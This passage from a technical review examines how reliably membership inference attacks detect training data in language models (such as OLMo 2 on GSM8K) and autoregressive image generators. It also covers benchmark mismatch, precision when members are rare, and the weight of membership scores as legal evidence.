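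Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since mathematical web pages and forum questions were hard to detect. Appearing late in training isn't enough to explain it either, because the chat conversations came later than the first set of GSM8K problems. Shi and colleagues also rule out repetition because web pages had the most copies, but they counted only exact copies. That count would miss the rewritten versions of well-known problems that developers often train on. It would also miss repeats in different formats, and OLMo 2 may have been trained on the same GSM8K problems in different formats at two stages.

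GSM8K's training and test questions might also differ in a way that a list of words doesn't capture. Running the same attacks on Pythia would test this, because its training data is older than GSM8K. Any AUC above 0.5 on Pythia would have to come from the questions themselves. However, a small difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole result. Zlib's AUC on GSM8K was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On the newer OLMo 3 family, it was 0.98 and 1.00.

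Benchmark organisers may have a much better chance of detecting a leak than a novelist or a newspaper has, because leaked test problems are probably more like GSM8K than like web pages.

### The effect of a mismatch

Shi and colleagues then made a second version of seven of the datasets, keeping the numbers of texts and tokens the same but choosing members at random instead of matching them to the non-members. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the average loss rose by 0.29, while Zlib's fell by 0.31. The AUC of another attack, EM-MIA, rose by 0.42.

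The models and the non-members hadn't changed, so the new choice of members caused all of these changes. A mismatch between members and non-members often inflates results, but it can also hide a real signal, and the results of two attacks that use the same losses can move in opposite directions. A ranking of attacks from a mismatched benchmark is therefore worth very little.

### When members are rare

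Even a well-matched benchmark usually has as many members as non-members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues examined LiRA's precision without assuming this equal split. They studied classifiers of images and purchase records, not sequence models, so their exact figures don't carry over to text.

The CIFAR-10 tests used reference models alone to set LiRA's threshold, with a target FPR of 0.001%. The table shows LiRA's precision averaged over the 256 target models, except in the last column, where precision is calculated from the pooled flags of all the targets.

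| Training of the target | Actual FPR | Precision, half are members | Precision, 1 in 10 | Precision, 1 in 100 | Pooled precision, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 95% |
| Regularised | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% | 6% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% | 5% |

The pooled figures, calculated from the paper's average rates, look much worse than the paper's own figures. The threshold worked fairly well for most of the regularised models, but a few models produced nearly all the false positives. A tester with one target model cannot tell whether it is one of those few.

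The list of flagged images also changed when Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. Any two runs shared about half of the images that either run flagged. Across twelve runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. The ranking of all the images was more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between runs. The researchers conclude that LiRA is better at ranking examples by risk than at picking out a few with certainty.

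Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argue that accuracy and AUC are misleading. They rightly recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, and testing pretrained and fine-tuned models separately. They also warn that an attack with an AUC of 0.7 that finds 20% of members at an FPR of 1% might be useless in practice. That depends on how common members are among the texts tested. The attack's precision would be 95% if half the texts were members, 69% if one in ten were, and 17% if one in a hundred were.

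The paper's proposed replacement is worse than the measures it would replace. It combines five signals into a score for each text, then averages the scores of all the texts, members and non-members together. An attack that gives every member 0.9 and every non-member 0.1 gets an average of 0.5, the same as an attack that gives every text 0.5. The paper also wrongly describes the attack of Hayes and colleagues as white-box and their data as assembled after training.

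### Why fine-tuned models leak more

The strongest results on text come from fine-tuned models. For example, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members in fine-tuned GPT-2 at a false positive rate of 1%. The best average AUC on OLMo-Detect corresponds to finding about 5% of members at the same false positive rate, assuming that member and non-member scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

One reason is the number of model parameters per training text. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model on 7 million texts, or 20 parameters per text. GPT-2 had about 12,000 parameters for each of its 10,000 fine-tuning texts, and it was trained on them last, for up to three passes. The tester could also use the base model to measure how hard each token was to predict before fine-tuning.

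Membership can be hard to detect even for fine-tuning data. On OLMo-Detect, the AUC was about 0.6 for the conversations used in ordinary fine-tuning and 0.50 for a set used to teach the model which of two answers people prefer. Those datasets are much larger and more varied than 10,000 texts from one source. The attacks also didn't use the model's earlier checkpoints. Since the developers of OLMo 2 published these, someone could run EZ-MIA or Window-Based Comparison on the same texts to measure how much of the difference comes from not using the base model.

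### Image generators

Some image generators predict an image token by token, much as a language model predicts text, and they leak far more. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested three families of these models, with 208 million to 2.1 billion parameters, all trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs. They used 10,000 of its training images as members and 10,000 of its validation images as non-members.

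Attacks designed for language models did badly at first. On the smaller models, they found about 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. The best result was 16.7%, from CAMIA's signals on the largest model, VAR-d30. *ICAS* attributes the poor results to how well these models generalise.

Kowalczuk and colleagues found up to 94.6% of members at the same FPR with a better score, so that explanation is wrong. These generators learn to draw an image both with a label, such as "spaniel", and without one. The tester computes the token probabilities both ways and uses the difference. Suppose a difficult training image has a loss of 6.0 with its label and 6.8 without, and an easy new image has losses of 5.0 and 5.2. The new image looks more like a member if the tester uses only the loss, but the training image has the larger difference, 0.8 against 0.2. The model's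 prediction without the label serves as a reference model, correcting for how hard the image is.

Repetition must also play a large part. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so VAR-d30 has about 1,600 parameters per image. Developers usually make hundreds of passes over these images, whereas they normally train a language model with about one pass over most of its data.

The same attack strategy does much worse on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Comparable attacks found only 6.4% of members, and repetition doesn't explain the difference. A token-by-token model gives an exact probability for every token, whereas a diffusion model's loss depends on the random noise that the tester adds, which probably makes members harder to identify. MAR, the third family, uses a small diffusion model to produce each token and leaked less than the other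 two, which fits this explanation.

Because each image provides so much evidence, Kowalczuk and colleagues needed to pool as few as four images to show that a set was in the training data, compared with about 200 for diffusion models. They also recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30 and five from MAR by supplying the first part of an image's tokens and letting the model complete the rest.

These were research models trained on a fairly small collection. A commercial generator may train on billions of images with few repeats, so it may not leak as much.

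### Membership scores as proof

Suppose an author claims that a developer trained on a particular essay, and the only evidence is a flag from an attack with an AUC of 0.68. If the attack's scores are normally distributed, it flags about 4.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 4.8. That would raise the probability of membership from 50% to 83%, or from 10% to 35%, depending on how likely membership was before the test.

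A negative result is almost useless to the developer. If the probability of membership was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to 49%.

Both figures assume that the FPR is 1% for essays like this one. The claimant can establish that only with suitable non-members, and the mismatch experiment shows how far a poor choice of them can move the result in either direction. The other side should at least ask for a blind baseline, which tests whether a classifier can separate the claimant's texts from the comparison texts without querying the model. If it can, the membership score doesn't prove that the model was trained on the claimant's texts.

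A publisher who tests 1,000 articles at an FPR of 1% should expect about ten flags even if the model trained on none of them. Those ten would look damning if presented alone, so the publisher should choose the texts and the threshold before running the test, and report every result.

An opposing expert who trains a new set of reference models may also get a different verdict on the same text. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues think that this kind of uncertainty weakens claims about individual records and makes it easier for people to deny that their data was included. It would help to repeat the test with several sets of reference models and report the range of likelihood ratios instead of a single yes or no.

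Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily the model could reproduce it. Claims that a model will or won't reproduce a text therefore need evidence other than the text's membership score.
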